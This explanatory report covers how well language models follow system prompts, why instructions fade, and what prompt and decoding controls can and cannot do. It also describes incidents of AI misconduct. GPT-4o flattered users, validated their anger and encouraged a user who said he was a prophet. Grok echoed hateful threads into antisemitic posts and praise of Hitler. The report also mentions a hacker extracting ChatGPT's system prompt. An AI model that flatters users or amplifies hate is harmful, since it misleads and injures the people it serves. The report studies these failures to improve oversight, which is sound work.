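In practice, lapses are unlikely to be independent. If a model obeys each of 50 rules in 99 per cent of answers, the share of answers that obey all 50 could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no answer contains more than one lapse, to 99 per cent, if the lapses all occur in the same answers. Rules also differ in how often they apply. If only five of the 50 rules in a customer-service prompt concern a question about refunds, the column for five rules is the relevant one.

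Models follow some rules much less reliably than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o followed simple instructions given one at a time. The model always obeyed a ban on commas and avoided forbidden keywords 95 per cent of the time. It met bullet-point requirements 88 per cent of the time, but requirements about the number of sentences only 73 per cent of the time.

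Ten of these instructions could plausibly appear in one prompt: keywords to include, how often to use them, forbidden keywords, the numbers of sentences and paragraphs, bullet points, a placeholder, a title, quotation marks and a ban on commas. Their average success rate is 93 per cent, but multiplying the ten rates gives an estimated 47 per cent chance of following them all. Dropping the rule on the number of sentences would raise that to 65 per cent, while dropping the ban on commas would change nothing. A developer who wants to shorten a prompt therefore gains most by removing the rules the model follows least reliably, or by having software enforce them.

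The multiplication assumes that a model obeys each rule as well in a long list as it does alone. Mu and colleagues tested longer lists with the system prompt of a text adventure based on the *Monkey Island* games. They added between 1 and 20 rules, each requiring specific text under a certain condition, and sent messages that met the conditions. The pass rates of all five models approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though the rules didn't conflict and the conversations were short. If a pass required obeying every rule, the models may still have obeyed most of them. A model that independently obeyed each of 20 rules 86 per cent of the time would obey all of them in only 5 per cent of cases.

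In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models on far longer lists, with between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a certain keyword. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models performed at about the same level as rules were added, up to some number, and then declined more sharply. A developer can therefore add rules for months without seeing any harm, then find that a few more make the model worse at following the whole list.

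Lists of keywords are an imperfect stand-in for a real prompt because every keyword applies to every answer, while most rules in a product apply only sometimes. A prompt with 500 conditional rules may therefore be easier to follow than a list of 500 keywords. *Prompt Design at Scale* continues this work with 10 to 160 rules, varying their format and placing them in either the system prompt or the user's message. It describes the decline in compliance as rules are added as "robust, now multiply-replicated".

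A rule's position can also matter. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions near the end of their input than near the start, so Claude Code's prompt used to include some instructions twice. Developers measuring how well a model follows a rule should test the rule in several positions, because one that works at the end of a short draft prompt may work less well once forty others are added after it.

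### Rules that clash with each other

A long list is also more likely to contain rules that contradict each other. Fifty rules form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. If one pair in 500 conflicts, the list contains two or three conflicts, and a list twice as long contains about four times as many.

The rules often come from different people. When Anthropic read transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Each request combined the system prompt, saved instructions for particular tasks and the user's message. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think more to do so, and a developer who checked only the finished code would not notice the extra thinking.

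A rule can also clash with the way a product works. Anthropic offers developers a block of instructions for agents that handle money, and it forbids Claude from sending a payment even after a person has approved it. In some products, however, a person sees the request for approval only after Claude calls the payment tool. The rule then prevents Claude from asking for approval, so Anthropic tells those developers to add a separate tool for requesting payments or to leave out two sentences of the instructions.

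### Why instructions fade in long conversations

One proposed reason why a system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows is that it receives a smaller share of the model's attention, the operation through which a model combines information from earlier tokens. For each token it processes, the model gives every earlier token a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

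a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Suppose that the system prompt has S tokens, the rest of the conversation has N, and each system token scores δ higher than the others. The system prompt's share of the attention is then

S exp(δ) / (S exp(δ) + N)

With δ at 0, a 500-token prompt gets half of the attention when the conversation is also 500 tokens long, 5 per cent at 9,500 tokens and 1 per cent at 49,500. For the prompt to keep its share as the conversation grows tenfold, δ must rise by about 2.3. Training can teach a model to score a relevant instruction that highly, and a model runs many such operations in parallel, so dilution can make the prompt's influence fade but doesn't have to.

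If dilution were the main problem, giving the system prompt more attention should help. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li and colleagues proposed raising the attention scores of the system prompt's tokens while the model writes. Mu and colleagues tried this in several configurations, including versions that changed only some of the model's middle layers, and saw little improvement.

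Another of their experiments points to a different cause. In 504 tests, they placed 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, either translation or role-play, between the system prompt and the final request. In half of the tests, they presented the examples as earlier turns, as if the assistant had done the unrelated task, and in the other half they put all the examples in a single user message. For the retrained Llama 3.1 8B, adding examples made the test harder only when they were separate turns.

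This difference probably arose because the model treated its apparent earlier answers as a pattern to continue. Dilution does not explain it, because both versions put a similar amount of text between the system prompt and the answer. Lei and colleagues likewise found that one off-topic answer made a restricted assistant more likely to give another. These tests used small or older models, and Mu and colleagues designed their examples to distract. In a normal conversation, most of the earlier answers would follow the system prompt, so the same tendency would help the model keep following it.

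If breaking a rule once makes a model more likely to break it again, the rule can seem to lose its effect gradually over a conversation. In a hypothetical example, a model breaks a rule in 2 per cent of its answers until its first lapse, and in 40 per cent afterwards. Averaged over many conversations, the rate would rise gradually, because the first lapse comes at a different point in each one.

| Turn | Conversations with an earlier lapse | Chance of a lapse at this turn |
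|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 10 | 17% | 8% |
| 20 | 32% | 14% |
| 40 | 55% | 23% |

In this example, the instruction never weakens with distance. The average lapse rate rises smoothly from 2 to 23 per cent because some conversations lapse at some point and mostly don't recover, while others never lapse. Dilution, in which the instruction slowly loses its force, could produce the same rise. A tester can tell the two explanations apart by looking only at conversations with no lapse by turn 40. Under dilution, the next answer should be more likely to lapse than the first one was, whereas in this example the risk would still be 2 per cent.

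### Repeating the instruction

The usual remedy is to repeat the instruction close to where the model will write. For very long conversations, Anthropic recommends putting reminders in the user's turn. *FinPersona-Bench* also offers some experimental support for repetition, from tests on simulated financial agents.

A reminder brings the instruction closer but leaves earlier lapses in the conversation, where the model can still imitate them. Starting again with a fresh input removes those lapses and brings the system prompt close again. Anthropic suggests considering this for long coding projects, where Claude can recover the state of the work from files. A customer in the middle of a long complaint would lose more from a fresh start, unless the product carries over a summary.

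Newer models seem to need fewer reminders. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 has "strong instruction retention" in projects that last several days, but gives no figures. It also deleted the duplicate instructions from Claude Code's prompt for the newest models. But when Fable 5.1 works through a long series of tool calls, Anthropic still advises developers to repeat, after each round of results, the instruction to run independent calls together.

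Long sessions also cause problems mostly unrelated to forgetting. Fable 5 occasionally writes that it will run a command and then stops without running it, or suggests starting a new session because it is running out of room. The second problem is most common when the software shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic therefore recommends hiding the countdown where possible, or otherwise telling the model it has plenty of space left. Here, text the developer added to the input triggers the unwanted behaviour, and removing that text works better than adding another rule.

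### Shorter prompts for newer models

The experiments with many rules used models from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models need fewer rules. According to Anthropic, a brief instruction can steer most of Fable 5's behaviour, and a short request for brevity works as well as a list of every wordy habit to avoid. Anthropic also calls a short instruction to be concise "effective" for Opus 5, whose answers tend to be long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly recommends describing the desired outcome and says that shorter prompts usually work better than detailed procedures.

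A short general instruction also reduces how much failures compound. If ten narrow rules each hold in 99 per cent of answers, all ten hold in about 90 per cent. A single instruction covering the same cases would do better even if the model applied it correctly only 95 per cent of the time. But the developer then depends on the model's judgement about what the instruction covers, and has a vaguer standard to test against.

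In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". One deleted instruction was to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. Its replacement is to write code like the code around it and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". Anthropic says older models wrote incorrect comments so often that the old rule was worth having, even though it was wrong for users who wanted documentation and for complex code that needed it.

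Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model writes bad comments in 30 per cent of tasks, and that a ban prevents them all but also removes useful comments in 10 per cent of tasks. The ban then improves the result in 30 per cent of tasks and harms it in 10 per cent. If a newer model writes bad comments in only 3 per cent of tasks, the same ban improves the result in 3 per cent and still harms it in 10 per cent.

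Anthropic removed less instruction than the figure of 80 per cent suggests, because it moved some of the text elsewhere. It put guidance on reviewing and verifying code into skills, which Claude loads when it needs them, and guidance on using tools into the tools' own descriptions. Claude also looks up the full descriptions of some tools only when it is about to use them. These changes reduce the number of irrelevant rules in the model's context at any one time, which the experiments with long lists also support, but a session that needs a code review will still load the rules for it.

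"No measurable loss" is also a weaker result than an improvement. If a model solved 80 per cent of 500 tasks, its scores with two equally good prompts could easily differ by two or three percentage points by chance, so a real loss of that size might go unnoticed. Coding evaluations usually check whether the program works, but many of the deleted rules concerned other things, such as comments and planning documents. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code every day and would probably notice if those became much worse, but the published result does not measure them.

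Anthropic's advice on examples has changed less consistently. The Decoder reports that Thariq Shihipar, who wrote the announcement, told developers that examples "tend to constrain" the newest models. Yet Anthropic's general guide still describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. The two statements are compatible if they concern different tasks. Shihipar's article is about examples of how to use tools, where a model may find a better way than the one it has seen. Constraining the model is useful when a developer wants every answer in the same format.

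A prompt written for an older model can be too forceful for a newer one that follows instructions more closely. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did, so a line such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." can make them use the tool too often. Anthropic suggests "Use this tool when..." instead. For Opus 5, it recommends deleting instructions to double-check work, because the model already does this and the instructions make it check too much. Anthropic's newest guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, also covers instructions written for earlier models.

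The newest models still don't follow every short instruction. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still thought first at medium effort or above when told to answer directly without deliberating. Effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks, and Anthropic tells developers to lower it instead. Lowering the effort does not reliably shorten Opus 5's answers, but a written instruction does. Whether to use a prompt or a setting therefore depends on both the behaviour and the model.

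Smaller models need separate testing. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026 for fast, high-volume work such as classification and routing (*Claude Haiku 5.5*). Anthropic's overview of its prompting guides lists "system prompt adherence in chatbots" among the ways Haiku 5.5 differs from Haiku 4.5, but has no such entry for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. A company that moves a chatbot from one of those larger models to Haiku to save money should repeat its tests of the system prompt, including those in which the user asks for something the prompt forbids.

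## Prompt changes in live products: GPT-4o and Grok

Companies can edit a system prompt while people are using the product, as OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence) both did in 2025. In April, OpenAI rewrote part of ChatGPT's prompt to stop GPT-4o from flattering its users, but began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day. In July, xAI's chatbot Grok published a series of antisemitic posts, which xAI blamed on a few lines that a software update had added to Grok's instructions.

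### How an update made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which GPT-4o warmly encouraged a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own Model Spec has a section against such behaviour.

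The update combined several changes to training, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

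An invented example shows how this can happen even if the new reward counts for less than the old one. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than an equally good honest one, while user feedback scores it 0.3 higher. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, training on the main signal alone multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−2), or about 0.14. If the combined reward is 60 per cent main signal and 40 per cent feedback, the two effects cancel out and training leaves the odds of flattery unchanged, which makes them about seven times what they would have been under the main signal alone.

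OpenAI tested the update before release but did not catch its sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", though sycophancy was not on their list of things to check and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the evaluations and the user trial, and later described this as the wrong call.

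The trial with users was a poor check on this update. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would do well in both the training and the trial. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that flattering answers win in side-by-side comparisons but become unbearable when every answer is flattering.

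### The prompt edit and the rollback

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night and started restoring the previous GPT-4o on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI did not publish the prompt, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the versions from before and after the edit. Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* compares them. The old version told GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

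Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI at first attributed the problem to the original system message and called the edit an "antidote". OpenAI later said the line about matching the user's vibe was not the cause and the edit was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. If so, the line alone can't explain the sudden change, although the retrained model may have responded to it more strongly.

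OpenAI says the edit quickly reduced much of the harm, but it has not published how much flattery remained or explained exactly why the edit was not enough. The most likely reason is that the new rewards had changed the model's weights, which the edit did not alter. The new wording also covered only part of the problem, since a model told to avoid flattery might still encourage a rash decision or agree that a user's anger was justified. OpenAI could also restore the previous GPT-4o, which was a good alternative, but it had no goblin-free version of GPT-5.5 to restore when it wrote the Codex instruction.

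Even after this, the company promised in its first report to refine both its training and its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

### Grok's unauthorised change in May

Grok is available as a private chatbot and as a public account on X, the social network xAI owned. Anyone who types "@grok" in a post can get a public reply. The public account has its own system prompt, and the incidents of May and July both involved it.

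In an earlier, smaller incident in February, someone at xAI had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction after users found it. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a recent recruit from OpenAI and argued that the system had worked, because users could read the prompt.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for Grok's public account without authorisation. Grok began bringing up claims of a genocide of white South Africans, for which there is little evidence, in replies about unrelated subjects such as business software. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that whoever made it had bypassed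 the company's review process. The statement did not name the person or include the wording of the change.

*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes an instruction that ends by telling Grok to apply it "even if the query is unrelated". If that wording is accurate, Grok was following its prompt closely, and the failure was in xAI's control over who could edit the prompt.

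A few days later, Grok expressed scepticism about the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI did not at first say whether this had the same cause. It later attributed the reply to the same unauthorised change. An instruction about one political topic doesn't obviously explain a reply about another, so either the change was broader than xAI described or the explanation is incomplete.

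### The antisemitic posts in July

Two changes to Grok's instructions preceded the July posts. xAI made the first deliberately, on 6 or 7 July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were substantiated. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media".

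According to xAI, the second change was an accident. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated the software that prepares Grok's input, and the update added a block of old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full statement, including the block. By removing lines and testing the results, xAI identified three that it held responsible. They told Grok to:

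- speak bluntly, even if this offended politically correct people;
- work out a post's tone, language and context, and reflect them in the reply;
- reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its values and to reinforce whatever views users had already introduced in a thread, including hate speech. This is plausible because a reply to a thread has the earlier posts in its input, so an instruction to reflect their tone is dangerous when the posts are hateful. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread and an example for the next reply. One off-topic answer similarly weakened the restricted assistants that Lei and colleagues tested. The same block of old instructions also called for "truth-seeking and neutrality", but that did not prevent the posts.

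The posts included antisemitic remarks, praise for Hitler and Nazi references. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Grok sometimes produced them without a user asking for them. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI also attributed the posts mainly to Grok echoing other people. Both explanations fit the echoed posts better than the unrequested ones, though Grok could also echo a thread's hateful tone without anyone asking for a hateful reply.

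xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and switched off the public account's replies at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the old instructions, ran simulations of the threads that had triggered the posts, and added monitoring and checks before release.

The posts also affected the next model, Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral joke based on the posts. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) reports that xAI dealt with both problems by editing the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis. A copy of the Grok 4 prompt in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, also tells the model to reject inappropriate earlier posts by Grok that it finds in its searches.

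### Why the prompt seemed weak in one case and powerful in the other

The old ChatGPT prompt told GPT-4o to match the user's tone, and OpenAI concluded that this line did not cause the fault. xAI blamed several lines in Grok's prompt, including a very similar one that told Grok to reflect the tone of a post. Both companies could be right, because the models were working in different settings. ChatGPT is usually matching the tone of one person in a private conversation. Grok was replying in public threads where some people were trying to provoke it, and another line told it not to worry about causing offence. A reviewer could not have predicted the effect of either line by reading it alone.

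OpenAI needed a prompt to change nearly all of the affected answers, whereas a small share of hateful replies was enough to cause a crisis at xAI. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an instruction shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by 4.

| Behaviour | Before the instruction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, which the instruction discourages | 90% of answers | 14% of answers |
| Hateful replies, which the instruction encourages | 0.01% of replies | 0.54% of replies |

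The two instructions are equally strong. The first looks inadequate because one answer in seven still contains flattery. With the second, more than 99 per cent of replies are still free of hate, but an account that writes 100,000 public replies a day would go from about 10 hateful ones a day to about 540.

Nobody has published the share of Grok's replies that were hateful, so it is unclear how much the lines changed its replies on average. In *No, Grok, No*, written the day after the worst posts, Mowshowitz acknowledges that the circulating examples were cherry-picked and that users had engineered some of them. He also says Grok had not become a propaganda machine in every context, and cites a reply that criticized Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service.

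A New York Times test gives a better idea of the average effect of Grok's prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, with system prompts xAI had used at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to name either side with the May prompt but named the left with the 6 July prompt.

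By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times report excerpted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder describes Grok as still leaning left on those issues, but a move to the left is stronger evidence of limited control than a lean that was already there. If xAI wanted a general shift to the right, its edits had the opposite effect on roughly 14 of the 41 questions.

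In each case, the fix that worked was undoing the change that caused the fault. OpenAI's fault came from training, so the company had to restore the old weights. If xAI's account is right, the July fault came from text in the input, and deleting that text fixed it.

### How far Grok's training may have contributed

xAI maintains that the July fault was independent of the underlying language model. Some evidence supports this. The company reported no effect on its other services, and Mowshowitz likewise found no reports of similar behaviour in the private chatbot. The Times also tested a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers to the political questions were much more neutral. If these products used the same weights as the public account, something in the public account's input must have triggered the posts.

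But training can affect how easily a prompt pushes a model into bad behaviour, even if the model behaves well without that prompt. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two models write a hateful reply to a hostile thread with log-odds of −12 and −7. These correspond to about one reply in 160,000 and one in 1,100, so a test of a hundred replies would probably find no hateful ones from either model. An instruction that adds 5 to the log-odds raises the first model's rate to 0.09 per cent and the second's to 12 per cent.

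Mowshowitz suspected a difference of this kind. He was confident that the "politically incorrect" line would not have produced such posts in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and thought fine-tuning had probably played a large part. But he wrote before xAI revealed the block of old instructions, so his argument concerns a milder line than those the company eventually blamed. He also quotes an observer who noticed that xAI had recently removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results, which could have made Grok more credulous without any change in training.

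There is evidence that xAI wanted to influence Grok's politics through training. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that the company told people helping to train Grok to look out for "woke ideology". Musk later asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, according to a HeraldNet column. Neither report establishes how the model answering on 8 July was trained. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, concludes that training probably played a role, but counts the instructions Grok receives as part of its training, so the conclusion does not separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

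xAI's own statements also differ. In its first response, on 8 July, it spoke of updating the model "where training could be improved". Three days later, it put the fault entirely in the software around the model.

The timing is another difficulty. In Mowshowitz's account, the trouble began over the weekend of 4 July with partisan replies, followed by antisemitic insinuations about the film industry and then the most extreme posts. He does not date each post, but the old instructions could not have caused any posts from that weekend, because the update came late on Monday 7 July. The deliberate prompt change, new training or the sources Grok was finding would have to explain those replies.

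Researchers would need the exact model and the complete input from before and after each change to settle the question. They could then test the model with the old instructions, with the deliberate prompt change, with both and with neither, and run the same inputs through another company's model. xAI has published the lines it blamed, but no failure rates from its own experiments. The public record does not establish who made the May change or why.

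### Fast edits and slow tests

A prompt can carry information that did not exist when the company trained the model. The Claude Opus 5 prompt quoted in Willison (2026) includes a notice about a suspension, connected with export controls, that happened after the model's training data ended. Without the notice, Claude might have denied that the suspension happened. OpenAI's edit to the GPT-4o prompt was useful for the same reason: it reached users while the rollback was still under way.

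Companies can introduce mistakes just as quickly. xAI says it tests new models by themselves, then connects them to the public account for further tests, including attempts to provoke them. The tests cover the account's system prompt and simulate many kinds of X user. But in May someone bypassed the review of prompt changes, and in July the harmful text arrived through a software update. A reviewer who read only the current prompt file in July would not have seen it. Reviewers have to check the complete text that the model receives, including any text added by software.

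A prompt change can reduce quality even after weeks of testing. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality before the line went live on 16 April 2026. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

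Anthropic wrote the limit for Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6's score on the same evaluation also fell by 3 per cent. In March, Anthropic had already made Claude Code worse for some users by lowering the default reasoning effort and introducing a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Because the three problems affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general decline, and the company at first struggled to tell them from normal variation in feedback.

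A gradual release limits the number of people who see a mistake. If a company gave a new prompt to 1 per cent of users for the first day, a fault like Grok's would affect about a hundredth as many replies before the company could stop it. But a subtle problem takes longer to find, because fewer users can report it. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o shows that a small release helps only if the company measures the right thing.

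### Review and publication since the incidents

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates early and announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT. Most of these promises concern new model versions, and OpenAI did not describe a separate review process for prompt edits. In January 2026, its release notes did announce the prompt change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, which is consistent with its promise to announce changes.

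In April 2026, Anthropic committed to run a broad set of evaluations on each model every time it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Instructions meant for one model should now reach only that model. Changes that might make Claude less capable also get a longer trial and a gradual release.

xAI's main public measure after the May incident was to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised stricter checks on employees' edits and a team to monitor Grok's replies around the clock. Less than two months later, the public account was posting hate speech for much of a day before xAI switched it off.

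Publishing the prompts did not expose the July fault either. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about not being afraid to offend people had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Automatic publishing would still miss text that other software adds later, unless the system publishes the complete input.

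In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited only xAI and Anthropic, out of eight companies, with publishing prompts for their leading systems. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. xAI then seems to have stopped updating its collection. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* listed the last change as six months old. This fits Willison's remark in spring 2026 that Anthropic was the only major company publishing its chat prompts. xAI has since released several more models, including Grok 4.7 in September 2026, so the old prompts are a poor guide to what Grok now receives.

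The Future of Life Institute quotes a measure in the European Union's code of practice for AI under which companies that sign the code include the system prompt in a report on each model, along with the principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. This could give regulators prompts that the public never sees. But a report records the prompt at one moment, so it could miss a short-lived change such as the instructions that xAI blamed in July, which were live for only 16 hours.

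## Controls outside the prompt and how to test them

Reviewing a system prompt can expose harmful lines, but it can't ensure that the model follows the rest. A developer who wants answers without em dashes or bullet points can also change how the software picks tokens, correct the finished text or retrain the model. Some of these controls offer guarantees that no prompt can, but they can also make the writing worse.

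In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built and compared several such controls for a related problem, the stock phrases (which they call slop) that language models overuse in fiction. Their software identifies the phrases a particular model overuses, blocks them while the model writes, and can then train the model to use them less.

### Finding the phrases a model overuses

Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit. They then compared how often each word or short phrase appeared in the model's writing and in human writing:

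ρ = f_model / f_human

The human frequencies for single words came from a general database, and those for phrases of two or three words came from Reddit stories and old books on Project Gutenberg. The researchers dropped very common words before counting phrases, so "heart hammered ribs" covers sentences such as "her heart hammered against her ribs".

Google's Gemma 3 12B used that phrase 1,192 times as often as people did, the word "shimmered" 2,882 times as often, and the name Elara 85,513 times as often. Elara's ratio is so high partly because people hardly ever use the name. If people used a word once in 100 million words, a ratio of 85,513 would mean that the model used it about once in 1,170 words. A much lower ratio can be just as noticeable for a common pattern. Some models, for example, wrote sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people did.

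Many models share writing habits. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models that Paech and colleagues profiled. But the lists of overused words differed between model families, and a list drawn from fiction would miss the habits of a model writing business reports.

### Backing up and choosing again

The simplest way to block a word is to ban its first token, which can block other words too. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" blocks every word that starts with that token. The Antislop sampler, the part of the software that picks tokens, instead waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

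1. The model writes as usual while the software records the probabilities at each position.
2. When a banned phrase appears, the software returns to the position of its first token.
3. It lowers that token's probability and picks again.
4. If it picks the same token again, it lets the phrase stand and moves on.

The reduction depends on a strength s between 0 and 1:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

A strength of 0.2 divides the probability by 100, and 0.4 divides it by 10,000. The sampler also discards any token that is much less probable than the best remaining one, so that a ban doesn't force the model to write nonsense.

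Paech and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the banned list. After the model writes "The art of", "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "Mural", has 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 lowers the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still a twentieth as probable, below the cut-off of a tenth, so the sampler keeps "Tapestry".

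The same setting can remove a phrase that has good alternatives. Suppose a story has reached "Princess", and the model gives "Elara" a probability of 0.6 and "Nadia" 0.1 (invented figures). Dividing by 100 leaves "Elara" at 0.006, less than a tenth of "Nadia", so the sampler discards "Elara". Paech and colleagues got the best balance at a strength of 0.4, which removed 90 per cent of the banned phrases from ordinary writing but still let the model use them when a user asked for them.

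In the main test on Gemma, the sampler removed every banned phrase, and GPT-5 rated the writing slightly higher than before. With 8,000 phrases on the list, banning the first token of each phrase lowered the quality score from 68 to 28 out of 100 and made the text repetitive and incoherent.

The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation. With 1,000 banned phrases, the same hardware produced 69 per cent less text, so each answer would need about 3 times as much computing time. With 8,000, it produced 96 per cent less, which means about 25 times as much. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, and a list containing only em dashes and bullets would cause far fewer restarts. Like contrastive decoding, the sampler needs the model's token probabilities. It must also be able to continue a half-written answer, which many commercial services don't allow.

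### Training the habit out

Retraining avoids the delay because the finished model runs at normal speed. Paech and colleagues' method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), trains the model on the places where the sampler backed up. Each training example contains the text up to that point, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. For example, the text might be "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token "Elara", and the alternatives "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

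For each alternative, the training measures how far its logit is above that of the rejected token. If this gap is Δ and the target gap is m, the penalty is

w × log(1 + exp(m − Δ))

where w shrinks to zero as Δ approaches m. With the default m of 2, the training stops pushing once an alternative is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. Two further penalties limit how far the logits can move from their original values. The penalty is loose for the rejected token and its alternatives, and strict for the rest of the vocabulary.

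The table compares this method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Mu and colleagues used to strengthen system prompts. Both methods used the same training examples. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Gemma 3 12B | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 59.0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 55.9% |
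| FTPO, 4,000 phrases | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 56.5% |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 59.2% |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 54.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 57.1% |

FTPO removed more phrases than DPO and did much less harm, but it still had side effects. With the shortest list, Gemma lost 3.1 points on MMLU and 3.8 on long stories. The longest list caused no such loss, so some of the difference may be random variation between training runs.

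FTPO's results depend heavily on its limits on the logits. In a separate test, FTPO with its default settings removed 84.5 per cent of the phrases. Effectively switching off the rule that stops it from pushing the logits further raised this to 98 per cent, but the quality score collapsed to 20 and the model repeated single words. Holding the target logits closer to their original values kept quality high but removed only 56 per cent of the phrases. Llama 3.3 70B was so easily damaged that the researchers retrained only its output layer, which removed 66 per cent.

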